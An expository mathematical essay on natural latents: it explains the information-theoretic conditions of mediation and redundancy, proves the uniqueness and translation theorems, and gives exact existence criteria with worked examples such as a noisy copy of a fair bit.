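# When Natural Latents Exist, and How Stochastic and Deterministic Natural Latents Are Related

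## Latent variables, mediation and redundancy

Natural latents are a tool from probability theory for studying when different minds must share concepts. Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still have quite different internal structures, a point that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Matching predictions therefore don't guarantee shared concepts.

*Natural Latents* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2025) considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who have learned the same probability distribution over some observations but each explain the observations with their own hidden variables. Roughly, Alice can be sure that her hidden variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses, when hers explains all the dependence between two parts of the observations and she can also work out its value from either part alone. A variable with both properties is a natural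 latent.

Alice and Bob might stand for a human and an AI system, people from different cultures, or an old scientific theory and its successor. Wentworth and Lorell think concepts mostly do converge in practice: babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks seem to contain concepts that humans recognise, and engineers can merge separately trained networks. These observations don't guarantee convergence, and the theorems guarantee it only where a natural latent exists, which depends on the probability distribution. Defining these terms exactly requires a way to measure information.

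### Information in bits

A noisy copy of a fair bit is about the smallest interesting example. X1 is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. X2 equals X1 with probability 0.9 and differs from it otherwise. The outcomes "both 0" and "both 1" then have probability 0.45 each, and the two mismatches have probability 0.05 each.

The entropy of a variable, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log2 P(x), measures uncertainty about it in bits. Conditional entropy, H(X1|X2), is the average uncertainty about X1 that remains for someone who knows X2. Mutual information, I(X1;X2) = H(X1) − H(X1|X2), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X1 from learning X2. It is symmetric in X1 and X2, and it is zero exactly when they are independent. Conditional mutual information, I(X1;X2|Λ), is the average mutual information between X1 and X2 for someone who knows Λ.

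The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same variables:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log2 [P(x)/Q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. One can think of it as the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from P when using the model Q instead of P.

| Quantity for the noisy copy | Working | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of X1 | fair coin | 1.000 |
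| Conditional entropy of X1 given X2 | −0.9 log2 0.9 − 0.1 log2 0.1 | 0.469 |
| Mutual information of X1 and X2 | 1 − 0.469 | 0.531 |
| KL divergence of the true distribution from two independent fair coins | 0.9 log2(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log2(0.05/0.25) | 0.531 |

The last two rows agree because mutual information is always the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the distribution that treats the variables as independent.

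### What counts as a latent

*Natural Latents: The Math* (2023), the post that introduced the framework, takes the distribution of the observables, P(X1,X2), as given. Any rule P(Λ|X1,X2) for sampling a value of Λ given the observables then defines a latent. Statisticians usually start instead with the hidden variable and treat it as producing the observables, as a die's bias produces its rolls.

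For the die, the latent "bias" becomes a random draw from the posterior distribution over biases, given the rolls. The average energy of a gas is simpler because the state of the gas determines it, so the "sampling" involves no chance. The reversal loses no information, since P(X1,X2) and P(Λ|X1,X2) together determine the full joint distribution, which can be factored in either direction.

This choice reflects a picture in which the frequencies come from the world and each agent adds its own latents. It also gives "exists" a precise and fairly weak meaning. A natural latent exists if some table of conditional probabilities has the right properties, whether or not any agent has ever used it.

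### Mediation and two forms of redundancy

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) gives a toy example. One person draws a picture out of random green and purple lines and sends only the green lines to a friend, who adds random purple lines to make a second picture. The two pictures are X1 and X2, and the green lines are the candidate latent Λ.

Mediation means that the observables are independent given the latent:

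I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0

Once someone knows the green lines, the purple lines in one picture give no further information about the other picture, so the green lines mediate between the pictures. The whole first picture, X1, also mediates, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn about X1. Mediation therefore ensures only that a latent contains enough information, and a second condition is needed to exclude the excess.

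That condition is redundancy, and it comes in two forms. Stochastic redundancy requires that either observable alone give as much information about the latent as both do:

I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0 and I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0

Deterministic redundancy requires that either observable alone fix the latent's value:

H(Λ|X1) = 0 and H(Λ|X2) = 0

The green lines satisfy both forms because either picture shows them. The first picture as a whole satisfies neither form, because the second picture does not determine the first's purple lines.

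A latent that satisfies mediation is a stochastic natural latent if it also satisfies stochastic redundancy, and a deterministic natural latent if it also satisfies deterministic redundancy. Outside toy cases, the quantities that measure these conditions are rarely exactly zero, so they are treated as errors, one for mediation and two for redundancy. *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025), a post that offered a prize for relating the two kinds of latent, requires each error to be at most some ε. Other work adds the errors together. The sum is at most three times the largest error, so the choice mainly affects constants.

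### From diagrams to mutual information

The original posts contain few of these formulas. Wentworth and Lorell write their conditions as Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show which variables each variable depends on. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* starts with a distribution and uses a diagram to state a property that the distribution may or may not have, whereas most people use a diagram to define the distribution. The error of a diagram is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the product of the diagram's factors.

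The diagram for mediation is X1 ← Λ → X2, which corresponds to the product P(Λ)P(X1|Λ)P(X2|Λ). Its error is the average, under the true distribution, of

log2 [ P(X1,X2,Λ) / (P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ)) ]

The numerator equals P(Λ)P(X1,X2|Λ), so P(Λ) cancels and leaves the average of log2 [P(X1,X2|Λ) / (P(X1|Λ)P(X2|Λ))]. For each value of Λ, this is the KL divergence of X1 and X2 from independence. Averaging over Λ gives the mediation error, I(X1;X2|Λ).

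For redundancy, the diagram is the chain X2 → X1 → Λ, with the product P(X2)P(X1|X2)P(Λ|X1). The first two factors multiply to P(X1,X2), which cancels, leaving an error equal to the average of log2 [P(Λ|X1,X2)/P(Λ|X1)]. This is I(Λ;X2|X1), the information that X2 adds about the latent once X1 is known. Swapping X1 and X2 gives the other redundancy error. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) state the conditions as conditional mutual informations and note that these are equivalent to the KL versions.

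The deterministic condition uses an unusual diagram, Λ ← X1 → Λ, in which the same variable appears twice. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) explains the two appearances as two variables that always have equal values. Two such variables can be independent given X1 only if X1 determines them both. To calculate the error, call the copies Λ and Λ′. The true distribution gives nonzero probability only to cases where they agree, and that probability is P(X1)P(Λ|X1). The diagram assigns the same cases the probability P(X1)P(Λ|X1)P(Λ|X1), because it treats the copies as independent given X1. The ratio of the true probability to the diagram's is 1/P(Λ|X1), and the average of its logarithm is H(Λ|X1). The error is therefore the average number of bits needed to specify the latent for someone who already knows X1.

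### Every deterministic latent is also stochastic

In terms of entropies this takes one line:

I(Λ;X2|X1) = H(Λ|X1) − H(Λ|X1,X2) ≤ H(Λ|X1)

The entropy on the far right is the deterministic error, and the stochastic error equals it minus a nonnegative term. The same holds with the observables swapped, and both definitions use the same mediation condition. A deterministic natural latent with error ε is therefore a stochastic natural latent with error at most ε.

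A given latent can be a stochastic natural latent without being a deterministic one. For example, the latent could be the green lines together with the result of a coin toss unrelated to the two pictures. The pictures are still independent given this latent, and once someone has seen one picture, the other tells them nothing more about the coin, so all three stochastic errors are zero. But nobody can work out the coin toss from a picture, so H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) are now 1 bit each. With a hundred tosses, they would be 100 bits each. *Natural Latents: The Math* uses the example of a coin's bias bundled with the amount of rainfall in Honolulu on a day in 2033.

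The useless part isn't always a separate piece that one can drop. In a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a reader gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. Given the temperature, the mirror and the skin are roughly independent. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, but is still uncertain about the temperature in degrees. Another commenter pointed out that this requires the mirror to fog at about the same temperatures that give people goose pimples. Here the deterministic latent is a coarser variable, namely whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs.

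In these cases, removing the randomness does not increase the errors. The noisy copy of a fair bit is different. The table below gives the errors of four latents for that example, in bits and rounded. Each pair of redundancy errors lists first the error for someone who knows X1, then the error for someone who knows X2.

| Latent | Mediation error | Stochastic redundancy errors | Deterministic redundancy errors | Total, stochastic | Total, deterministic |
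|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.531 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 0 and 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| Copy of X1 plus an unrelated coin toss | 0 | 0 and 0.469 | 1 and 1.469 | 0.469 | 2.469 |
| The common value if X1 and X2 agree, a coin toss if they differ | 0.004 | 0.186 and 0.186 | 0.286 and 0.286 | 0.377 | 0.577 |

The constant latent has only one value, so it is perfectly redundant but accounts for none of the dependence between X1 and X2. Its total error is the mutual information, I(X1;X2). The copy latent accounts for all of the dependence, but it also includes the information in X1 that X2 lacks, which gives an error of H(X1|X2). Harwood and Gillen point out that both latents are available for every pair of observables.

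The rule in the last row tosses a coin when the two bits disagree. This is better than both the constant and the copy by the stochastic standard, because the coin toss hides which observable held which value. But it is worse than both by the deterministic standard, because the toss counts as unexplained entropy. Removing the randomness would worsen the stochastic score.

### More than two observables

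*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) distinguishes strong redundancy from weak redundancy. Strong redundancy requires each observable alone to give as much information about the latent as all of them together. For example, a thermometer in any one part of a bucket of still water gives the temperature of the whole. Weak redundancy requires only that the observables still give this much information when any one of them is removed. The bias of a die approximately meets the weak condition but not the strong one, since 999 rolls give nearly as much information about it as 1,000 do, while a single roll gives almost none. With only two observables, the conditions are equivalent, because removing one leaves a single observable.

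The post illustrates the gap with a hidden quantity θ that has a standard normal distribution and 24 instruments that each measure it with independent normal errors of standard deviation 0.5. With θ itself as the latent, the mediation error is zero, the weak redundancy error is 0.030 bits and the strong redundancy error is 2.139 bits, so θ is an excellent natural latent by the weak standard but a poor one by the strong standard. Both redundancy errors can be checked by hand from the variance of θ, which is 1/5 given one reading, 1/93 given 23 and 1/97 given all 24. For normal variables, the information gained is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of variances. Going from one reading to 24 therefore adds ½ log2(97/5) ≈ 2.139 bits, and going from 23 to 24 adds ½ log2(97/93) ≈ 0.030 bits.

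Even weak redundancy can fail after a change that seems harmless. *Natural Latents: The Math* considers replacing the die's bias, drawn from its posterior distribution, with the exact average frequencies of the faces in the rolls. Anyone who has the exact frequencies and all the rolls but one can work out the missing roll by counting. The last roll therefore adds a good deal of information about the frequencies, and redundancy fails. The sampled bias is a natural latent because sampling adds a little noise.

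The usual way to get from weak to strong redundancy is to group the observables. For example, if X1 is the first 500 rolls and X2 is the other 500, either half alone gives a decent estimate of the bias. This is one reason most of the theory concerns two observables. It also means that whether a natural latent exists always depends on how the world is divided into observables, and a latent that is not natural for one division may be natural for a coarser one.

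The definition of "natural latent" has changed in both of these respects. The 2023 post used stochastic conditions and, for many observables, weak redundancy. The 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell uses deterministic conditions and strong redundancy, which are much harder to satisfy.

### Two questions about existence

With no limit on the error, a natural latent of either kind always exists, because the constant latent is one, with total error I(X1;X2). Existence is therefore a meaningful question only when the error has to be small, and in particular well below that of the constant latent. The noisy copy doesn't do well by that measure, since the best latent in the table has an error of 0.377 bits, against 0.531 for the constant latent. Wentworth and Lorell write that natural latents do not always exist, even approximately. In the exact case, the test for existence amounts to sorting the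 possible outcomes into separate blocks.

Another question is whether the existence of a stochastic natural latent for a pair of observables guarantees that a deterministic one exists too, with an error not much larger. The two latents need not be the same, so a coin toss attached to the green lines is not a counterexample. The answer affects what sort of translation between agents one can hope for. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) notes that under the weak form of the stochastic conditions, one agent's latent is only a stochastic function of the other's. The deterministic conditions make it very nearly an ordinary function. They are also easier to work with, but fewer latents satisfy them.

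In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for an answer to whether the existence of a stochastic natural latent implies the existence of a deterministic one. They published a proof that August, but it contained an invalid step. Lorell (2026), in *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, gave a computer-checked proof that the implication holds for two observables with finitely many values, up to a constant factor in the total error. The size of that factor is still an open question. So is when natural latents exist, because the theorem assumes a stochastic latent.

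## The uniqueness theorems and their assumption that a natural latent exists

The best-known theorems about natural latents assume that one exists and describe what follows. They all come from one inequality about two kinds of latent, mediators and redunds. A mediator is any latent that satisfies mediation, such as the whole first picture in the example of the green and purple lines. A redund is any latent that satisfies redundancy, such as the number of green lines, which anyone can count in either picture. Roughly, the inequality implies that every mediator determines every redund.

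### A mediator determines every redund

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* explains the intuition by comparing the mediator to a pipe that is the only way for information to get from X1 to X2. If someone can work out the number of green lines from X1 and also from X2, that number must have gone through the pipe, so they can work it out from the pipe too.

For the exact statement, let Λ be a mediator with error m, so that I(X1;X2|Λ) = m. Let Λ′ be a redund whose deterministic errors, H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2), are each at most r. Then

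H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ m + 2r

The proof starts by splitting the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X1 would remove and a part that would remain:

H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1)

The remaining part, H(Λ′|Λ,X1), is at most H(Λ′|X1), because knowing more never raises average uncertainty. So it is at most r. For the part that X1 removes, add X2 to Λ′, which can only increase the mutual information, and then apply the chain rule:

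I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2)

Here I(X1;X2|Λ) is m, and I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) is at most H(Λ′|X2), which is at most r. Adding everything up gives m + 2r.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem in this style. Wentworth and Lorell use diagrams instead. They start from X1 ← Λ → X2, which has error m. Since X1 nearly determines Λ′, they can attach a copy of Λ′ to X1, which adds at most r to the error. They attach another copy to X2, which also adds at most r. Deleting X1 and X2 leaves the diagram Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, whose error is H(Λ′|Λ).

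The information-theoretic post adds that nearly the same steps work when entropy is replaced with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. That version is about particular strings and doesn't require a joint probability distribution over observables and latents, an assumption some readers may find suspicious.

If the two redundancy errors differ, the bound is m plus their sum. No better bound holds in general, because this one is reached when the mediator is the constant latent and the redund is the pair (X1,X2), though both are terrible choices. For the noisy copy of a fair bit with q = 0.1, these choices give a bound of 0.531 + 0.469 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits, which is exactly the entropy of the pair.

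### Smallest mediator, largest redund

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund, so the theorem applies to it in two ways.

Because a natural latent Λ is a redund, every mediator determines it. If another mediator has error m″ and Λ has redundancy errors of at most r, the uncertainty about Λ given that mediator is at most m″ + 2r. This property is called minimality, since a natural latent is the smallest mediator in the sense that all other mediators contain it. For example, the whole first picture contains the green lines.

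Because Λ is also a mediator, it determines every redund, leaving at most m + 2r′ bits of uncertainty about a redund with errors r′. A natural latent is therefore the largest redund, a property called maximality. For example, someone who has the green lines can count them, measure them or find the longest one.

Two natural latents must therefore determine each other. If all their errors are at most ε, each has at most 3ε bits of entropy given the other. Adding the bounds for the two directions gives a neater version for natural latents Λ and Λ′:

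H(Λ|Λ′) + H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ total error of Λ + total error of Λ′

Wentworth and Lorell also draw an informal conclusion about minds. A system that has to predict some observables from others through a narrow channel should tend to represent the smallest variable that suffices, while a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track the largest variable that each input reveals on its own. If a natural latent exists, both have a reason to represent the same thing. This is the most direct link between the theorems and the claim that minds converge on shared concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell include the existence condition with the words "when they exist".

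### Translation between Alice and Bob

The translation theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observables into X1 and X2, and that each has a latent that mediates between them. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, but she doesn't know which mediator Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

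The "if" half is just minimality. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it determines Alice's.

The "only if" half follows from the fact that Bob can use X1 itself as his latent, since X1 always mediates. If Alice's guarantee covers this case, X1 must determine her latent. Bob could also have used X2, so X2 must determine it too. Alice's latent therefore satisfies redundancy, and it satisfies mediation by assumption, so it is natural.

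The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is essential. Without it, she could get her guarantee from a constant latent, which is a function of anything Bob could use but carries no information.

The argument also works with errors. Suppose Alice's latent mediates exactly, and Bob's can be any latent that also does. In the worst case, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is at least the larger of her two redundancy errors, since Bob's latent could be X1 or X2 itself. By the theorem, it is at most the sum of the two errors. The best guarantee Alice can have is therefore within a factor of two of her larger redundancy error, so she can have a good guarantee roughly if and only if a good natural latent exists.

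*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* presents an earlier form of the "only if" argument as the main reason for singling out these conditions. Many conditions might be sufficient for translation, but this argument shows that Alice needs these.

One could fairly object that nobody would use a copy of an observation as a hidden explanation of it. Wentworth and Lorell claim that the conditions are necessary only "absent further constraints" on Bob. The theorem doesn't cover cases where we know that Bob's latent has to be simple or has to resemble a human concept, and in those cases Alice might be able to get a guarantee without a natural latent.

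### The weaker result for stochastic latents

The theorems so far use deterministic redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell used stochastic redundancy in an earlier version of their paper, dated March 2025, and got a weaker conclusion. In that version, a mediator Λ contains everything that a redund Λ′ reveals about the observables:

I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) = 0

This is compatible with a great deal of uncertainty about Λ′ itself. Suppose Alice's latent is the green lines plus a coin toss, and Bob's is the green lines plus a different coin toss. Both are stochastic natural latents, and each carries the same information about the two pictures. But Bob can't work out Alice's coin toss. He can only toss another coin to get a latent with the same statistical relationship to the pictures as Alice's. In the March version's terms, Alice's latent is a "stochastic function" of Bob's.

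*Natural Latents: The Math*, in which Wentworth and Lorell first proved the stochastic theorems, removes this noise by replacing each value of a latent with the distribution it implies over the observables. The coin toss then disappears, because heads and tails imply the same distribution. For two exact natural latents, knowing both gives the same distribution over the observables as knowing either one, so their implied distributions are equal and the two latents become the same variable.

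The stochastic version also needs an assumption about how the two latents are related. Alice's model specifies the probability of her latent given the observables, and Bob's model does the same for his. Neither model specifies how the two latents depend on each other once the observables are known. The March version assumes that they don't:

I(Λ;Λ′|X1,X2) = 0

It calls this the independent latents condition. The theorem is false without it. Suppose that X1 and X2 are unrelated fair coin flips and that Bob's latent is a third fair coin flip, N. Bob's latent is a mediator, because there is no dependence between X1 and X2 to explain. Let Alice's latent be 0 if N equals X1 and 1 if it doesn't. Someone who has seen only X1 and X2 still regards Alice's latent as a fair coin flip, so both of its stochastic redundancy errors are zero. But someone who knows N can work out X1 from Alice's latent, so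 her latent adds one bit of information about the observables to what Bob's provides, and the theorem's conclusion fails.

It is easy to find where the proof needs the assumption. The deterministic proof used H(Λ′|X2) to bound I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2). With stochastic redundancy, the available bound is

I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2) ≤ I(Λ′;X1|X2) + I(Λ;Λ′|X1,X2)

The term I(Λ′;X1|X2) is a redundancy error, and the independent latents condition sets I(Λ;Λ′|X1,X2) to zero. The rest of the proof then gives m + 2r again, now as a bound on the information about the observables that the mediator lacks. The condition holds automatically for a deterministic redund, because once the observables are known, the redund has no remaining randomness that could be shared with another latent.

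Alice can always make the condition true by resampling, which means replacing her latent with a fresh draw from its distribution given the observables. The new latent has the same joint distribution with the observables as the old one, and its randomness is independent of Bob's. But the guarantee then applies to the new latent, which may not be the one Alice was using.

Working with deterministic latents alone avoids stochastic functions, the question of how to combine the two models, and the extra assumption. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had already noted that the mathematics becomes much shorter and gives better bounds, though some tools, such as resampling, are lost. In August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell wrote that they expected to "largely abandon" stochastic latents, and that rewriting their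 paper with deterministic latents would remove its weakest parts.

A Bayesian's model usually contains many quantities that the data only partly determine, such as the exact temperature of the bathroom with the foggy mirror. This raised the worry that deterministic latents might exist much less often than stochastic ones, in which case the simpler theorems would apply to far fewer cases. The August proof was supposed to rule this out.

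Its failure did not affect the theorems in the September paper, which assume deterministic redundancy. But it removed the main reason for thinking that this assumption loses little generality. Lorell's computer-checked proof later provided a new reason.

### What the theorems leave when no natural latent exists

The minimality, maximality and translation theorems all assume that a natural latent exists. The noisy copy with q = 0.1 has none, so the theorems don't apply to it.

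All four combinations of X1 and X2 can occur in this example. If a variable is a function of X1 and also of X2, its value when X1 = 0 must equal its value when X2 = 0 and its value when X2 = 1. The same is true when X1 = 1, so the variable has only one value. The only exact deterministic redund is therefore the constant latent, which doesn't mediate between X1 and X2, so there is no exact natural latent.

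**Minimality.** A distribution without a natural latent still has many mediators, but it has no smallest one, meaning a mediator that every mediator determines. This follows from the argument about Bob's awkward choices. X1 and X2 are themselves mediators, so they would each determine a smallest mediator Λ, and Λ would then be a natural latent.

Agents can disagree here even if neither uses a copy of an observable. Suppose Alice believes in a hidden switch that is on with probability 4/9. When the switch is on, X1 and X2 are both 0. When it is off, each is independently 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise. Bob also believes in a switch that is on with probability 4/9, but when his is on, X1 and X2 are both 1. When it is off, each is independently 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

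Both models give exactly the noisy copy's distribution. In Alice's, for example, "both 0" has probability 4/9 + 5/9 × 0.01 = 0.45, and "both 1" has probability 5/9 × 0.81 = 0.45. Both switches mediate perfectly between X1 and X2. Because the two models give the same distribution, no amount of data about X1 and X2 could show which is right.

The two switches are related, since they are never on at the same time. But if they are related only through the observables, knowing the position of Bob's switch still leaves 0.401 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, which has an entropy of 0.991 bits. This is a small example of Quine's problem, and minimality doesn't help with it.

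The informal argument about narrow channels weakens too. A system that predicts X2 from X1 has to keep the value of X1, while one that predicts X1 from X2 has to keep the value of X2. Even though both compress as much as they can, the variables they keep differ a tenth of the time.

**Maximality.** A largest redund can exist without a natural latent. In this example, the largest redund is the constant latent, because every exact deterministic redund is constant. Wentworth and Lorell's example is two flips of a coin with unknown bias. The bias would explain the dependence between the flips, but two flips are too few to identify it. If every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the flips are also a fair bit and a noisy copy of it, with q = 1/3.

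*Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* has a short proof that an exact redund with the greatest possible entropy contains every other exact redund. Pairing it with any other exact redund gives another exact redund, which can't have more entropy than the original, so the other redund adds no entropy. With finitely many values, an exact deterministic redund of this kind always exists. When redunds have errors, the proof is not enough, because the errors of a pair can be as large as the sum of its members' errors.

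So minds might still converge on a largest redund where no natural latent exists. But that redund could leave most of the dependence unexplained, and in the noisy copy it explains none of it. The same post describes the gap between the largest redund and the smallest mediator in terms of entropy. A latent with less entropy than the largest redund can gain entropy without harming redundancy, and one with more entropy than the smallest mediator can lose entropy without harming mediation. Between these two entropies, improving one condition worsens the other. A natural latent exists when the two entropies are equal. In the noisy copy, the range between them starts at zero and ends no higher than 0.991 bits, the entropy of Alice's switch.

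**Translation.** If no natural latent exists, the theorem becomes an impossibility result. Whichever mediator Alice uses, at least one of X1 and X2 doesn't determine it, so Bob could have a latent that doesn't determine hers.

The actual Bob may still share Alice's concepts, because he has a similar brain, learned from similar data or was taught by Alice. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement in such cases, but it isn't evidence against it either. The similarity observed between people's concepts, or between those of separate neural networks, is only indirect evidence that natural latents exist, since it could have other causes.

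Whether an approximate natural latent exists is a matter of degree. For the noisy copy, the total errors of the constant latent and the copy of X1 add up to 1 bit, so the theorem allows these two latents to differ by up to 1 bit. They differ by exactly that much, since one contains X1 and the other contains nothing. When errors are this large, two latents can both be approximately natural and still have no information in common.

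If q is reduced to 0.01, the total error of the copy of X1 falls to 0.081 bits. Any other deterministic natural latent with an error that small must match the copy to within 0.162 bits, adding the uncertainty about each given the other. The constant latent's error rises to 0.919 bits, so it is no longer a comparable alternative. The uniqueness theorem is informative here because the copy's error and the 0.162-bit bound are small compared with the 1 bit of information in the copy.

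## Proofs for the exact case

When all three errors must be exactly zero, we can take any finite table of probabilities and determine whether a natural latent exists by drawing a graph and checking some arithmetic.

### The component graph

We can draw a graph with a point for each value of X1 and a point for each value of X2, leaving out values that never occur. A line joins a value of X1 to a value of X2 if the two can occur together, that is, if P(x1,x2) > 0. Two points belong to the same component if a path of lines connects them.

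In this table, for example, X1 and X2 have four values each, and eight of the sixteen combinations are possible:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The values 1 and 2 of both observables form one component, and the values 3 and 4 form the other, with no line connecting the two.

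Let C be the label of the component that contains the observed values. X1 and X2 each determine C, because a line joins any two values that occur together. C is therefore an exact deterministic redund for every distribution. In the table, C is a fair bit.

The survey *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (Yu and Tan, 2022) describes the same components with a random walk. The walk starts at a value of X1, moves to a value of X2 drawn from its distribution given that value, then moves to a new value of X1 drawn given that X2, and so on. It can reach every value in the component where it starts, and it never leaves that component.

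### The largest exact redund

No exact redund contains more information about the observables than C does. To prove this for deterministic redunds, suppose Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). The two ends of any line are values that can occur together, so f1 and f2 must give the same value at those ends. Λ therefore stays the same along any path of lines, so it has a single value in each component and is a function of C.

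The argument for stochastic redunds is nearly the same, with distributions in place of values. If I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0, then P(Λ|x1,x2) = P(Λ|x1) for every pair that can occur. If I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0 as well, the same quantity also equals P(Λ|x2). The distribution of Λ is then the same at both ends of every line, and so throughout each component. Once someone knows C, the observables say nothing more about Λ:

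I(Λ;X1,X2|C) = 0

So the component label is an exact maximal redund for every distribution over finitely many values. The entropy argument in the previous section showed only that a largest deterministic redund exists, whereas this proof identifies it and also covers stochastic redunds. Ahlswede and Körner (2006) gave a version of the proof in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript that dates from 1974. The proof relies on exact equality along every line, and small discrepancies can add up along a path, so it doesn't extend directly to approximate redunds.

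### The existence criterion

An exact natural latent exists if and only if X1 and X2 are independent within each component.

One direction is immediate. If the observables are independent within each component, then C mediates between them. Since C is always a deterministic redund, it is then an exact deterministic natural latent.

For the other direction, let Λ be any exact natural latent, stochastic or deterministic. X1 determines C, so adding C to X1 changes nothing, and the chain rule gives

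I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(C;X2|Λ) + I(X1;X2|C,Λ)

The left side is zero because Λ mediates. Neither term on the right can be negative, so both are zero. Since Λ is also a redund, it is independent of the observables given C, so dropping Λ from the last term doesn't change its value. Hence I(X1;X2|C) = 0, which means X1 and X2 are independent within each component.

The middle term, I(C;X2|Λ), equals H(C|Λ) because X2 determines C. This is zero, so Λ determines C. An exact stochastic natural latent therefore always consists of the component label and possibly some randomness that is independent of the observables given the label, as in the example of the green lines with a coin toss attached.

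It follows that if an exact stochastic natural latent exists, then C is an exact deterministic natural latent. The approximate version of this result turned out to be far harder to prove.

Wentworth and Lorell state the criterion as a requirement that the observables be independent given "the value of a deterministic constraint" between them. In the table above, the constraint is that X1 and X2 are always in the same block. The graph shows the constraint, if there is one, so no one has to guess it.

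We can also test for an exact natural latent without a graph, by comparing the distributions of X2 given each value of X1. An exact natural latent exists if and only if every two of these distributions are either identical or have no possible value of X2 in common. In the table, the rows for X1 = 1 and X1 = 2 give identical distributions, while those for X1 = 1 and X1 = 3 give distributions that don't overlap. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) uses a related check, which amounts to merging values that imply the same distribution over the other variable and then seeing whether any uncertainty remains.

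### How the criterion fails

Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, notes that a distribution that fails the criterion always contains a small piece that fails it. One can choose two values of X1 and two of X2 so that the four cells of the resulting 2×2 table have one of two defects:

- Three cells are positive and one is zero.
- All four are positive, but the products of the two diagonals differ.

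If two lights are never both on and the other three combinations each have probability 1/3, their distribution has the first defect. The zero in the table doesn't separate the outcomes, because the other three cells connect them all. The noisy copy of a fair bit has the second defect, because 0.45 × 0.45 does not equal 0.05 × 0.05.

Csirmaz also shows that a distribution that fails the criterion can't have stochastic natural latents with errors as small as one likes. His proof concerns the set of triples

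⟨I(X1;Λ|X2), I(X2;Λ|X1), I(X1;X2|Λ)⟩

for all possible latents Λ. These happen to be the three stochastic errors, although the paper is about information theory and doesn't mention natural latents. A latent never needs more values than the number of cells in the table plus three, which makes the set closed and bounded. If it doesn't contain the point where all three errors are zero, it must stay some positive distance away from that point.

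His main tool is an inequality that Makarychev and colleagues found in 2002. For any two additional variables U and V, every latent satisfies

total stochastic error ≥ I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|U) − I(X1;X2|V) − I(U;V)

Only the left side depends on the latent, so a single choice of U and V that makes the right side positive rules out an exact natural latent and gives a lower bound on the error of every approximate one.

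For the noisy copy with q = 0.1, U and V can be copies of X1 and X2, except that with probability 0.03 both are overwritten, U with 1 and V with 0. The right side is then about 0.004 bits, so no latent for this distribution can have a smaller total error. This bound is weak, since the best latent in the earlier table had a total error of 0.377 bits.

### A leak between the blocks

The 4×4 table meets the criterion. It has two components with probability 1/2 each, and within each component all four cells are equally likely, so X1 and X2 are independent there. The label C carries 1 bit, equal to the mutual information between X1 and X2, and all of its errors are zero.

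If we spread a probability of 0.01 evenly over the eight empty cells, each gets 0.00125, and each cell in the blocks falls from 0.125 to 0.12375. Every combination is now possible, so the graph has a single component. C becomes a constant, and the largest exact redund drops from 1 bit to 0. X1 and X2 are still strongly dependent, so no exact natural latent exists.

For practical purposes, however, the block label is still as good a concept as it was before the leak. Let the latent be X1's block label, which tells whether X1 is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. The block labels of X1 and X2 are a noisy copy of a fair bit with q = 0.01, and an observable's exact value within its block gives no further information about the other observable. X1's label therefore has the same errors as the copy of X1 in that example: 0 bits for mediation, 0 bits given X1 and 0.081 bits given X2, by either standard. The constant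 latent's error is again 0.919 bits.

Because of the leak, the label is no longer unique. X2's block label has the same errors with the observables swapped, and the two labels disagree 1% of the time. If Alice used one and Bob the other, each could translate the other's label with only 0.081 bits of uncertainty.

### Distributions without zeros

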